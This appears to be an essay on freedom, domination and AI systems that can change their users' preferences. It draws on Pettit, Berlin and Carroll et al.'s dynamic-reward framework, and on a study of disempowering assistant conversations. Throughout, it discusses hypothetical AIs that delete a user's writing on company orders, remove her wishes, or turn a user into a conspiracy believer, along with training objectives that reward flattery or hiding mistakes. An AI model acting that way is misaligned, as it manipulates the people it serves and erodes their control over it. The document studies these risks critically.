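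Some philosophers accept what Berlin finds absurd, that a perfectly contented slave is free. They can point out that people sometimes describe losing a desire as a liberation, as when a man who has stopped craving cigarettes says he is free of them. That seems true, but it is a different kind of freedom, because the craving was an obstacle to other things he wanted, such as saving money or running upstairs. If the government had banned cigarettes, he would still be forbidden to smoke after he lost the craving.

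A defender of Mara's AI might say that it acted on her real wishes, because deep down she always wanted a quiet life. Berlin responded to similar arguments from governments. He accepts that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them, but he rejects the further claim that a "real" self hidden inside the person has already agreed to it, so that it isn't coercion at all. The rulers Berlin had in mind still faced open objections from the people they coerced, whereas an AI that can alter Mara's wishes can get her to agree openly as well.

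### An AI that has nothing to refuse

Pettit puts the difference between Hobbes and Berlin in a formula. Let P(A) be the probability that a person chooses A, and let P(Int if A) be the probability that someone would interfere if they did. The expected interference is then:

P(A)P(Int if A) + P(B)P(Int if B)

On Hobbes's view, the lower this sum is, the more likely the person is to be free. On Berlin's view, P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) must both be low, however likely the person is to choose either option.

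Suppose the villain of Mara's novel closely resembles the founder of the company that made her AI. On the company's orders, the AI deletes every page she writes, but it never interferes with her gardening. If A is gardening and B is writing, P(Int if A) is 0 and P(Int if B) is 1. If she is equally likely to do either each morning, the expected interference is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so over 300 mornings the AI will delete her work about 150 times. Then the AI removes her wish to write. P(A) rises to 1 and P(B) falls to 0, so the expected interference is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

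She has gained no new option, since the AI would still delete any page she wrote. The sum would also have been 0 if the AI had left her wish alone and stopped deleting her work. Expected interference is a fair measure of how often the AI gets in her way, and she may be glad that it no longer does. But it is a bad measure of her freedom, because it is 0 both when the AI lets her write and when it makes sure she never tries. A company that counted its assistant's refusals would have the same problem. It could accurately report a drop from 150 to none whether the assistant had begun granting requests or had stopped users from wanting to make them.

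Berlin's argument is less clearly a problem for an AI that removes Mara's wish to write but would never have touched her draft. The draft is still on her desk, and nothing would stop her from picking it up. Pettit could say that the AI took away the option of writing by manipulating her into avoiding it. It also matters what the AI would do if the wish came back. If it would remove the wish again by the next morning, then the AI, and not anything about Mara, prevents her from finishing a novel in that house.

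Even philosophers who exclude preferences from the definition of freedom can make this second point. On what they call the pure negative view, you are unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent you from doing it, regardless of what you want. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's reply to a criticism of this view, still leaves room for preferences to make a difference, as its title suggests. They might do so by changing how other people react. A contented prisoner becomes freer if a guard permanently stops locking his cell, but not if the guard would lock it again as soon as he tried to leave. Similarly, Mara's right to leave is worth something only if the gate would stay open if she wanted to go.

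Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees objected that leaving preferences out also has counter-intuitive results. They suggested that we might avoid these by considering the intentions of whoever imposes a constraint. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives an example that shows why someone might want to do that. A passenger on the Metro takes a seat, not knowing that it is the favourite of a woman who boards a few stops later. He has interfered with her plans but done her no injustice, and it sounds odd to say that he has made her less free. The pure negative view implies that he has, though, because he has prevented her from sitting there.

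If intentions matter, an AI that deletes Mara's pages to stop the book restricts her freedom, but one that loses them in a crash may not. Although that fits how most people would react, it makes her freedom depend on whether an AI has intentions, which is hard to establish. On the pure negative view, her freedom depends only on what the system would do if she sat down to write, which she could find out by trying. I think that is an advantage here, even if it means counting the case of the passenger on the Metro as a restriction of freedom.

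### Befriending the doorkeeper

Pettit thinks Berlin should have taken his own reasoning further. He gives a second argument with the same structure as the one about the prisoner.

1. Suppose that people are free in a choice as long as every door is open.
2. A hostile doorkeeper would close door B against you, so you aren't free.
3. You flatter him until he likes you, and he now leaves both doors open.
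4. By the first step, you are now free.

Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's liberation, because it means people could free themselves by "toadying and fawning and placating". He concludes that freedom requires there to be no such doorkeeper. His example of someone who depends on another's goodwill is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and indulges her, but in nineteenth-century Norway he could refuse her almost anything.

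Pettit and other republicans (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) use "domination" to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) restates the view that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom, and that a slave lacks this freedom however much latitude the master allows.

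The two arguments aren't quite parallel, though, because the contented prisoner is still locked in, while the flatterer's door has opened and he could leave and never see the doorkeeper again. Having to flatter may be humiliating, but it isn't absurd to say that he is freer than he was. Pettit would reply that as long as the flatterer stays within reach, he depends on the doorkeeper's continued goodwill.

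Carter and Kramer can explain much of what is wrong with the flatterer's position without appealing to domination. On their account, freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to a person. The flatterer can go through the door or be rude to the doorkeeper, but not both. A slave whose master is kind only to the deferential has lost many such combinations, even if the master never hits him.

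An AI could grant Mara's every wish without shaping her desires, and still have the power to stop. If it edits her chapters, pays her bills, books her trains and opens the gate, and no other system in her town can do these things, she might begin to humour it, perhaps by making the villain a little less like the founder. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, expects people to work to please a superintelligent AI much as dogs and cats work to please us. He takes the comparison from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets, and he replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

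But suppose that flattery makes no difference to this AI, and it will book Mara's train even if she insults it. She then has no reason to humour it, and every combination of actions is open to her. Pettit must still say that the AI dominates her, since it could refuse tomorrow. His argument about flattery can't support that verdict here, so he can rely only on the claim that depending on another's will is bad in itself.

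Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in a 2026 paper, sympathises with much of the republican approach but thinks we should object to something other than a loss of freedom. The title of Pettit's paper suggests that this is subordination. On that view, Mara might have a complaint about having a superior even though nothing she could want to do is closed to her. An AI with no interest in rank may not be able to be anyone's superior in the relevant sense, but the company that owns it can.

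### Possible interference and probable interference

Goodwill alone could meet Berlin's condition. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the AI is friendly and never interferes, and a 1% chance that it is hostile and always does. The probability that it would interfere if Mara took the train is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and it is equally low for every other choice she has. Pettit's stricter condition requires that, for each option, the probability of interference be low both if the AI is friendly and if it is hostile. If the AI is hostile, that probability is 1, even if the chance of hostility is only one in a million. A competing service or a switch that Mara could reach might lower the probability of interference by a hostile AI.

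Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson think people are unfree in proportion to the overall probability of interference. Their position is attractive because some sort of interference is nearly always possible. Four of Mara's neighbours could get together tonight and nail her door shut. If the mere possibility made her unfree, nobody would ever have been free. Republicans answer that the neighbours don't have this power at will, since the police would come. Critics then ask who restrains the police, and if the answer is the rest of the citizens, who restrains those citizens. At some point republicans seem to have to settle for interference being unlikely.

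Carter and Kramer also explain the slave's lack of freedom by how likely the master is to interfere. Goldwater notes, and Carter and Kramer accept, that whether the slave suffers interference then becomes a matter of probability and a contingent fact about the master. Pettit doesn't think this explanation is adequate. If the master has been gentle for thirty years and shows no sign of changing, an account based on probability may imply that the slave is hardly less free than the neighbours. Many people will find that hard to accept, although some of their resistance may come from knowing what actual slaveholders were like.

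For Mara's AI, the two accounts may disagree less in practice than in theory. Small risks add up over a lifetime. If the years are independent, a 0.1% chance each year that the AI will turn against her comes to about 5% over fifty years. A neighbour who turned against her would have to find accomplices and avoid the police, whereas the AI already controls the gate. And nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a system that its owners can change overnight. Someone who cares only about probability therefore has good reason to want the competing service and the switch. They would lose interest in both if they became sure enough of the AI, whereas a republican would still want them.

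### An AI that is certain never to turn

Republicans hardly need to ask whether a person's goodwill could be reliable enough to remove their worry, because even Torvald might wake up in a foul mood. But some people who work on AI hope to build systems whose goals never change. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to act against us pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks it would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. For us to remain free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

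It is hard to say what the difference between these two machines amounts to. Pettit's hostile case concerns what a power-holder would do if it turned hostile, and one can ask that even about something that never will, including a bridge. If the bridge into town were hostile to Mara, it would drop her in the river, but nobody thinks the bridge dominates her. What a thing would do with a will it can't have doesn't seem to affect her freedom, and the more firmly an AI's goals are fixed, the more it resembles the bridge.

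Sparrow says it is unclear whether a machine with such limits on its desires would still be an agent. That may matter because republicans tend to hold that only agents can dominate, where agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are beings with a general ability to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that fixed limits needn't end agency. A person who is incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, for example, is still an agent.

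Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God. A perfectly good God would never harm us, but could interfere in any of our choices, and we could neither overrule God nor meet God as an equal. If we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence because it would dominate us, then for the same reason we shouldn't want God to exist. Anyone who does want God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Some republicans would no doubt accept the conclusion about God. Others might say that God's power does reduce our freedom but that this loss isn't bad, and Luck considers a similar defence of friendly AI.

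Even if Luck is right, the comparison doesn't help Mara much, because an AI with a fixed goal can still interfere with her. If its goal is to keep her satisfied, it will interfere whenever that is the easiest way to satisfy her. The firmer the goal, the more certain she can be that the AI will remove any wish that is hard to grant. Sparrow makes a related point that if we fix an AI's idea of our interests, that idea might come to differ from our own. To prevent interference, the goal would have to be something like keeping all of Mara's options open and not shaping her wishes. Unlike any human master, an AI that was certain to keep to that goal might dominate nobody.

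But someone has to set the AI's goals, and whoever can set them can usually change them. If the company can send the AI new instructions, Mara depends on its goodwill, and the AI is only the company's instrument. This also answers the worry about agency, since a company can act intentionally even if its software can't. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that seemingly innocent AI systems can dominate citizens because the basic liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on such systems. This can happen even if nobody wants to rule anyone, as long as people can't do without the system and have no control over it.

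### Whether anyone can overrule it

On Pettit's republican account, a government doesn't dominate its citizens if it has to track their interests as they themselves judge them, and if they can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow considers an AI that would act only after asking people what they wanted and listening to their answers. He thinks this isn't enough, because the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

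*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) develops this by comparing such an AI with a central bank. Legislators let the bank set interest rates without consulting them, but they understand enough of what it does to object and occasionally change its mandate. If a bank has too much power, the republican remedy is to reform it. If an AI's power comes from the gap in ability between it and its overseers, it is unclear what to reform. A formal right to overrule the AI is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

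The off switch on Mara's wall, like her right to leave, doesn't protect her if the AI can remove her wish to use it. An independent inspector could press the switch for her, but if the inspector asked her first, she would say everything was fine.

Pettit's test is then too easy for the AI to pass, for much the same reason that Hobbes's was too easy for the prisoner, who met it by coming to want what the guards allowed. The AI can give Mara judgements that agree with its decisions, so that it tracks her interests as she sees them and she finds nothing to contest. A republican can object that the AI interfered without her control when it gave her those judgements, and that seems right. But then the AI must also answer to judgements other than her current ones, and republicans have to specify which.

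## Which preferences count when an AI can change them

Before the operation Mara wants to finish her novel, and afterwards she wants to look after her roses. An AI that has to answer to her judgement therefore needs to know whether that means her judgement before the operation or after it. A friend could treat her decently without settling this. But developers usually train an AI to maximise a score, and somebody's standards have to determine that score.

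Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and compare eight objectives for an AI that can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. They find that each objective either encourages influence that people may have good reason to object to or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

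### A person who can change

Computer scientists often describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s and the AI takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is the AI's horizon, or how far ahead it plans.

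A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's state of mind, θ. It has five parts:

- S, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the states of mind the person can be in
- A, the actions the AI can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in s′ and θ′, given their present states and the AI's action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

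The AI's actions can change the person, and the changed person can score the same events differently. Since θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, the AI changes θ both when it shows Mara invented reviews and when it removes her wish to write. Each θ can score any step, including steps at which the person is in another state of mind. For example, Mara as a novelist can have a view about spending next year as a contented gardener, and as a gardener she can have a view about her years of writing.

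Sometimes one policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, and then the AI can follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. A single reward function that treats Mara's state of mind as one more fact about the world would still have to count either the novelist's view of a given step or the gardener's. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has made that choice, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it, but the mathematics doesn't help anyone make it.

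### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. Bob's scores depend on his current outlook.

| Scored by | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
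|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standards | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered standards | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI adds up the scores as they occur, with Bob scoring each step by the standards he has when it begins. Doing nothing for H steps totals 10H. The first act of influence scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100 because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist. Constant influence therefore totals 100(H − 1) − 100. Inaction leads by 10 to −100 over one step and by 20 to 0 over two, but influence leads by 100 to 30 over three and by 800 to 100 over ten. If there are three or more steps, the AI does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

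One could accept this result, since Bob is far more satisfied as a believer if the numbers are right. Heathwood was willing to say something similar about the Brand-New Life. But adding the scores makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that. The original Bob could have protected himself by scoring the first act of influence at −10,000, the believer could then have raised his own scores in reply, and so on.

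In another of the paper's examples, the original and altered selves agree that they would rather the AI did nothing. Inaction is worth 5 and influence 0 under the original standards, compared with 25 and 20 under the altered ones. Over ten steps, though, inaction earns 50, while an AI that influences the person until the last step and then stops earns 185, only because the altered person rates both options higher. Mara's AI could likewise raise its score by making her rate more generously.

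### Planning further ahead, or less far

An AI that plans only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, which suggests keeping planning horizons short. To examine this idea, Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive. An objective creates one if every best policy makes θ change differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The definition includes side effects. If developers rewarded an AI only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change people, the objective would create an influence incentive even though the AI gained nothing from the changes.

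Theorem 1 in the paper gives conditions under which adding up scores as they occur must create such an incentive.

1. The situation has finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
2. The person has only two possible states of mind, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence.
3. The change requires a particular action in a state of the world that the AI can reach, and nothing can reverse it.
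4. After the change, some policy earns a long-run average score that is higher, by more than some positive amount ε, than the best average of any policy that never changes the person.

In symbols, the last condition is r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε. Here r̄ is the long-run average score per step, s₀ is the starting state of the world, s₁ is its state just after the change, and π′ ranges over the policies that never make the change. If all four conditions hold and the horizon is long enough, every best policy changes the person.

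The proof depends on the change causing a fixed loss while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 1,000 steps, so a sufficiently patient AI will make the change. Bob's case doesn't quite meet the third condition, because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but the arithmetic is much the same, with a long-run average of 100 against 10.

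The theorem is about optimal policies, which a real system may never find. It also doesn't imply that the change is bad, since a tutor whose pupils come to love algebra could meet its conditions.

Short horizons have a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the service later. An AI with a one-step horizon will choose the headline because it doesn't account for the later disillusionment. A longer horizon would account for it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for the AI to get users addicted, because addiction takes many steps to produce.

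There is no general rule for whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon to discourage influence. In one constructed case, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived case, influence is best for odd horizons and inaction for even ones.

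It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that looks short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time can still approach the policy of a long-range planner. This happens if it always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, its developers keep retraining the predictions on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, but whose messages can increase the share of a person's behaviour that follows it. The paper finds a sharp threshold in session length. In one worked example, the best policy for an AI rewarded by approval in each round never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance,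 although it doesn't restore what the person has already lost. Oberman studies reliance rather than preferences, but the result is a reason not to test an assistant in short sessions and then release a version that remembers its users for years.

### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, developers could change whose standards the AI uses. In the table, r(t, θ) is step t's score by the standards of state of mind θ. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t, and ends in θ_H. Σ sums over all steps, and the AI maximises the expected value of the formula.

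| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Counts only the person the AI has produced |
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Changing the person doesn't change the judge | Holds people to old standards and may still change them |
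| Natural shifts | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) r(t, θ) | People should develop as they would have without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ), allowing only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | Real-time scores are safe if there is no influence | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
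| Myopic | r(t, θₜ), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ∗) | One state of mind, θ∗, judges correctly | Somebody has to choose θ∗ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every possible θ must like the policy at least as much as inaction | No possible self is worse off | Often permits only inaction |

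The real-time objective is the one that makes Bob a believer. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the training of recommenders that learn from clicks over long periods, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one possible result "preference laundering", in which the system's own aims gradually become the user's wishes, so that it appears to be serving the user.

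The final objective favours influence even more. Influencing Bob is worthwhile even if there is only one step, because the believer then gives it 100, while an uninfluenced Bob would have given inaction 10. The objective ignores the original Bob's −100 and counts only later approval, so it inherits the problem that an AI can produce the approval it will receive.

Carroll and colleagues compare the final objective with a common way of training chatbots, in which people read finished answers and say which they prefer. The comparison is loose because a few paragraphs seldom change what anyone values. But an answer can change what its reader believes about it, so this training can reward answers that flatter the reader or hide a mistake.

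### The reluctant poet

Under the initial objective, the AI has to use the standards Mara had on the day she switched it on, so it can't improve its score by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that it can still have reason to change her, and adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* to show this.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his AI could motivate him. If he did live as a poet, he would come to dislike it and would score each step at −10. By Derek's initial standards, the AI should still push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. This objective was meant to remove the incentive to influence people, but it makes influence the best policy. Under the final objective, the best policy is also to influence him, by keeping him writing until the last step and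 then stopping, presumably so that his original ambition returns in time for him to approve of the life he has led.

According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. If so, the AI should stop pushing Derek once he has stopped caring about poetry. That seems humane in Derek's case, but the same view would let Mara's AI remove its reason to help with the novel by removing her wish. Luper doubts Parfit's argument for the thesis. Even if the thesis is true, Elster's point about the fox still applies, because the AI would have caused Mara's indifference.

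The AI might instead replan at every step, using whatever standards the person has at that moment. It would then release Derek as soon as he was unhappy, but if his ambition came back, it would push him into poetry again. Bob would stay a believer if he already was one.

Keeping the initial standards fixed has a similar effect on Bob. Suppose he already believes the conspiracy theory when developers record his standards. By those standards, the AI should keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers by chance, it should convert him again. Asking him again every year might not help, because by then he would say that he wants to remain as he is.

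Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking video game in which a human and a robot fill orders together, and the human comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first, the human likes only delivering finished plates. Each plate takes three onions, so a person who liked handling onions would have more to enjoy. Under the real-time objective, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the human starts handling onions. Under the initial objective, it has an incentive to stop the human from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they come to like it.

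The second robot would serve Mara badly if she gave up her novel after thinking for a month about honest reports from readers, because an AI with the initial objective would keep urging her to write. A fixed objective is also a problem for people who never change their minds. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixed values will stop fitting the world because AI systems change what those values mean in practice. For example, when millions of people use AI to generate text, whether a person or a machine wrote something becomes an ethical question that hardly existed when developers recorded the values. Mara may likewise have formed her wish to be a novelist when all novelists were people.

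### A better judge

Perhaps the initial standards fail because the only thing special about them is that they came first. A privileged objective instead uses the standards of whichever state of mind, θ∗, judges correctly. The most ambitious example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an aim for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and "were more the people we wished we were". According to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong, an online forum, the AI would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. LessWrong also reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost immediately, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

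Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to individuals. The extrapolated Mara is a θ∗ that the real Mara may never reach, so the AI can't flatter the extrapolated Mara or operate on her, which is an advantage over the first three objectives. But the AI has to start from one version of Mara. If it starts from the gardener, the person she wishes she were is probably a better gardener. If it starts from the novelist, it already gives the novelist's preferences priority, which is the same difficulty that informed-desire theories faced.

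θ∗ may also be hard to determine in practice. People's choices reflect both what they want and the mistakes they make, and the choices alone don't show which is which. No one can put Mara into an ideal state of mind and ask her, either. Even a correct θ∗ might not protect people from unwelcome influence. If the ideal judge thought that Derek ought to write poetry, the AI would keep him writing it even if he hated it.

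### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing a judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every θ the person could reach expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some θ's standards and at least as good by all the others'. The name ParetoUD combines the two conditions.

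The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could talk Taylor into either career. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided would be worst, so the AI may encourage either. It must not influence Bob, because his original self objects to any influence, and it must let Derek keep daydreaming.

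This caution may be excessive. The rule gives a veto to every self the AI could produce, including those that only serious manipulation would produce. Suppose the AI could turn Mara into someone who despises novels. That Mara would rather the AI did nothing than help with chapter nine, so the rule forbids it to help, even though it has no intention of creating her. An AI without this ability would be free to help. A natural fix is to exclude selves that could arise only through illegitimate influence, but then someone has to decide which influence is legitimate, and the rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

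In another way the rule isn't cautious enough, because it compares results and gives little weight to methods. In one of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The rule permits an AI to make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. It is also unclear what inaction means for an AI that already edits Mara's chapters and runs her house, since leaving would be a large intervention too. Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline can be hard to define, and recommend extra caution where it is.

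Their rule generalises a suggestion about nudges by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that the familiar test, whether the person approves of the nudge afterwards, often fails when the nudge changes what the person values. Pettigrew proposed a stronger condition, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

Pettigrew has a more permissive theory for people making their own decisions. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate may have different values afterwards. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* recommends that they think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values and decide by a weighted average of those values.

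Suppose we apply a simple version of this to Bob, with weight w on his original standards and 1 − w on the believer's. Constant influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) per step, and inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w). With equal weights, influence is worth 0 and inaction −45, so influence is preferred. Inaction is preferred only if Bob's original standards get more than about 65% of the weight. If the believer's standards count only when he comes to exist, inaction is worth 10 per step and the threshold falls to 45%. The result therefore depends on who belongs to the collective as well as on the weights.

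Carroll and colleagues worry that if a person reassesses the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. A further danger is that the AI will change how much weight Mara gives her former self. A weighted average also doesn't distinguish between a value Bob reached by himself and one the AI gave him, unless the weights reflect the difference. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

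### The same numbers, a different verdict

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she has energy, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. Bob's scores are the same, and the conspiracy content changes them in exactly the way the trainer's actions change Diana's. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana.

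1. The two cases have the same formal structure.
2. A rule that looks only at formal structure must treat them alike.
3. The right thing to do is different in the two cases.

So no such rule can be right about both Bob and Diana. The third premise is weaker than it looks, because nudging Diana against her present wishes may be paternalistic. The paper's table of verdicts rates leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. But it is easy to find a better case to pair with Bob's, such as a child who hates her reading lessons until she can read and is then glad she had them all.

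Someone could also reject the first premise by saying that the cases look identical only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them, such as whether Diana hired the trainer, whether it is honest with her, and whether she can switch it off. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice nobody could collect and record everything relevant. That is probably true, but a stronger reply is that even a complete record would not be enough. Colburn would search it for influence that had to stay hidden, and Mele for influence that bypassed Diana's judgement, and an AI could not work out from the record which of them was right. It would still need a moral theory, although more structure in the model would give that theory more information to use.

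The model can represent some objections to methods, since R_θ scores the AI's actions as well as their results. Mara could give honest advice a high score and brain surgery a very low one. But most of the objectives add that low score to later ones, so the AI may perform the surgery if the later scores are high enough. People who object to manipulation usually mean that the AI mustn't do it, even if the total score would be higher. The paper suggests letting people score changes from one set of standards to another, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) develops this idea and adds limits on influence.

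Other recent work shows how easily a method can track a change in someone's preferences without identifying its cause. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins. Its guarantees therefore don't cover an AI that can influence those preferences. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that tracks drifting preferences by giving old data exponentially less weight. This is sensible if Mara's tastes drift by themselves, but if the AI is changing them, her objection is part of the old data and counts for less and less.

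Even when an AI didn't influence a change in someone's preferences, it can be hard to know whether the AI should follow it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some people's moral judgements shifted over several sessions, and that certain participants came to rely on fewer features of each case. They may have become clearer about what mattered to them or stopped weighing all the information. The paper concludes that we need to know the mechanism behind the change before deciding whether an AI should follow it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where one person's changed standards can become part of another's social environment.

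*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) considers AI systems whose own goals change, comparing one that finishes a project and then makes an informed change of goals with one that fails and then has its objection erased. Both may approve equally afterwards, despite their different histories. Researchers could preserve an AI's earlier state and have it evaluate the same outcomes as the later one. Nobody can preserve Mara's earlier state this way, so once she has changed, the best evidence of her objection is whatever record someone kept.

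## What AI assistants in use show about approval and autonomy

Mara's contentment is weak evidence that the AI respected her, because the AI produced it along with her love of roses. Developers already record users' approval of existing assistants, though usually only as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This approval might be better evidence, because these assistants can't rewrite anyone's motives overnight. But it is good evidence only if people approve less often when an assistant undermines their judgement, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons to doubt that they do.

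### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really rank them that way, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

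A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these distortions. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a human's "moderate" would count as a match for the model's "severe". The rates of "severe" ratings below come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

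| What the AI may distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The person systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

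Moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

### Thumbs up, then regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across subject areas. A thumbs-up in this sample therefore makes it slightly more likely that a conversation was one of the worrying ones. However, people who rate conversations may not be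 typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

In one group of about fifty cases, users reported back after sending romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs that a distorted action or value judgement had actually occurred, but stayed above average in those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

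The way the researchers identified these cases explains part of the difference in approval between users who acted on bad advice and users who adopted false beliefs. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised adopted beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that people see through bad advice once they have acted on it but not through false beliefs.

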